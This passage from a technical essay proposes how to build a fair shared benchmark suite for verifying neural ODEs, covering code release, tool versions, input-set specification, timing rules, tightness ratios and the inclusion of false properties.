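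ARCH-COMP is a more natural place for neural ODEs. Besides its category for neural network control, it has one for nonlinear dynamics, which has traditionally used hand-written equations, such as models of chemical reactions and spacecraft rendezvous. A neural ODE also has a nonlinear right-hand side, so it would fit that category without a new kind of problem.

### What is public

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues have released their code in the NNV repository, in a folder for the 2022 conference, and Sayed and colleagues have released theirs on Zenodo, a research archive. The weights of the 2026 spirals, attractor and cartpole are in MATLAB functions, while the cruise-control models and classifiers are in MATLAB data files. Anyone who wants to try these models in JuliaReach or Flow\* has to translate them first, and could accidentally change them in the process.

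A code package also needs to state the exact version of each tool. Sayed and colleagues name CORA 2025.1.1 but only "NNV 2.0", which has been in development since 2023. Ladner and colleagues identify the exact source code snapshot (commit) for most of the competing tools. They also published the competition's evaluation platform, which runs tools in a Docker container on a local server and could be adapted for neural ODEs.

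### A fair shared suite

A shared suite would start with one file of weights per model, in a format every tool can read. Each input set has to be a box with explicit numerical bounds, since "an uncertainty of 0.01" is not enough, as the confusion over the spiral's initial set shows. Each problem also has to specify a final time and whether the property applies only then or throughout the run. For classifiers and other deployed models, the organisers would have to decide whether to verify the exact solution or a particular solver's output.

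VNN-COMP has rules on time limits, hardware and tuning. Benchmark proposers set a time limit for each instance, and the limits for one benchmark should total no more than six hours. Teams choose between cloud computers of equal cost, some with more processor cores and some with a graphics card. In 2025, participants fixed their parameters before the organisers published the final test sets, which makes it harder to tune a tool to one problem.

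The organisers measured start-up time on trivial networks in 2026 and found values from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, with 8.2 seconds for NNV. The 0.30 seconds listed for a TNODEV call is shorter than any of these start-up times. A suite for neural ODEs should report the first run and a repeated run separately, because Julia compiles code and CORA derives formulas during the first run.

Set size is harder to standardise, as the mismatched volumes in the 2026 paper show. Coordinate ranges would be fairer, because every tool can compute them whatever shapes it uses. For each coordinate i, the organisers could simulate many trajectories and report

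$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{width of the computed range}}{\text{width of the simulated range}}.$$

The geometric mean of these ratios gives one number for the whole set, and the largest ratio shows when a set is tight in most directions but too loose to be useful in one. A ratio clearly below 1 would mean that the set misses real trajectories. Coordinate ranges don't capture slanted shapes, so for classifiers the suite should apply the same ratio to differences between scores.

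The properties should vary in difficulty. For instance, one series of safe sets could be 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 times as wide as the simulated range, and the result would be the narrowest set a tool can verify within the time limit. This would test speed and tightness together, and would prevent developers from picking a safe set that suits their own tool.

A benchmark set also needs some false properties. On the six benchmarks with splitting, TNODEV returned 14 SAFE verdicts, 4 UNKNOWN and no FALSIFIED. Each of the six properties has a proof under at least one splitting rule, so a broken program that always answered SAFE would have got a perfect score. VNN-COMP guards against this by including benchmarks whose answers the organisers know in advance, some with counterexamples deliberately made hard to find. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.
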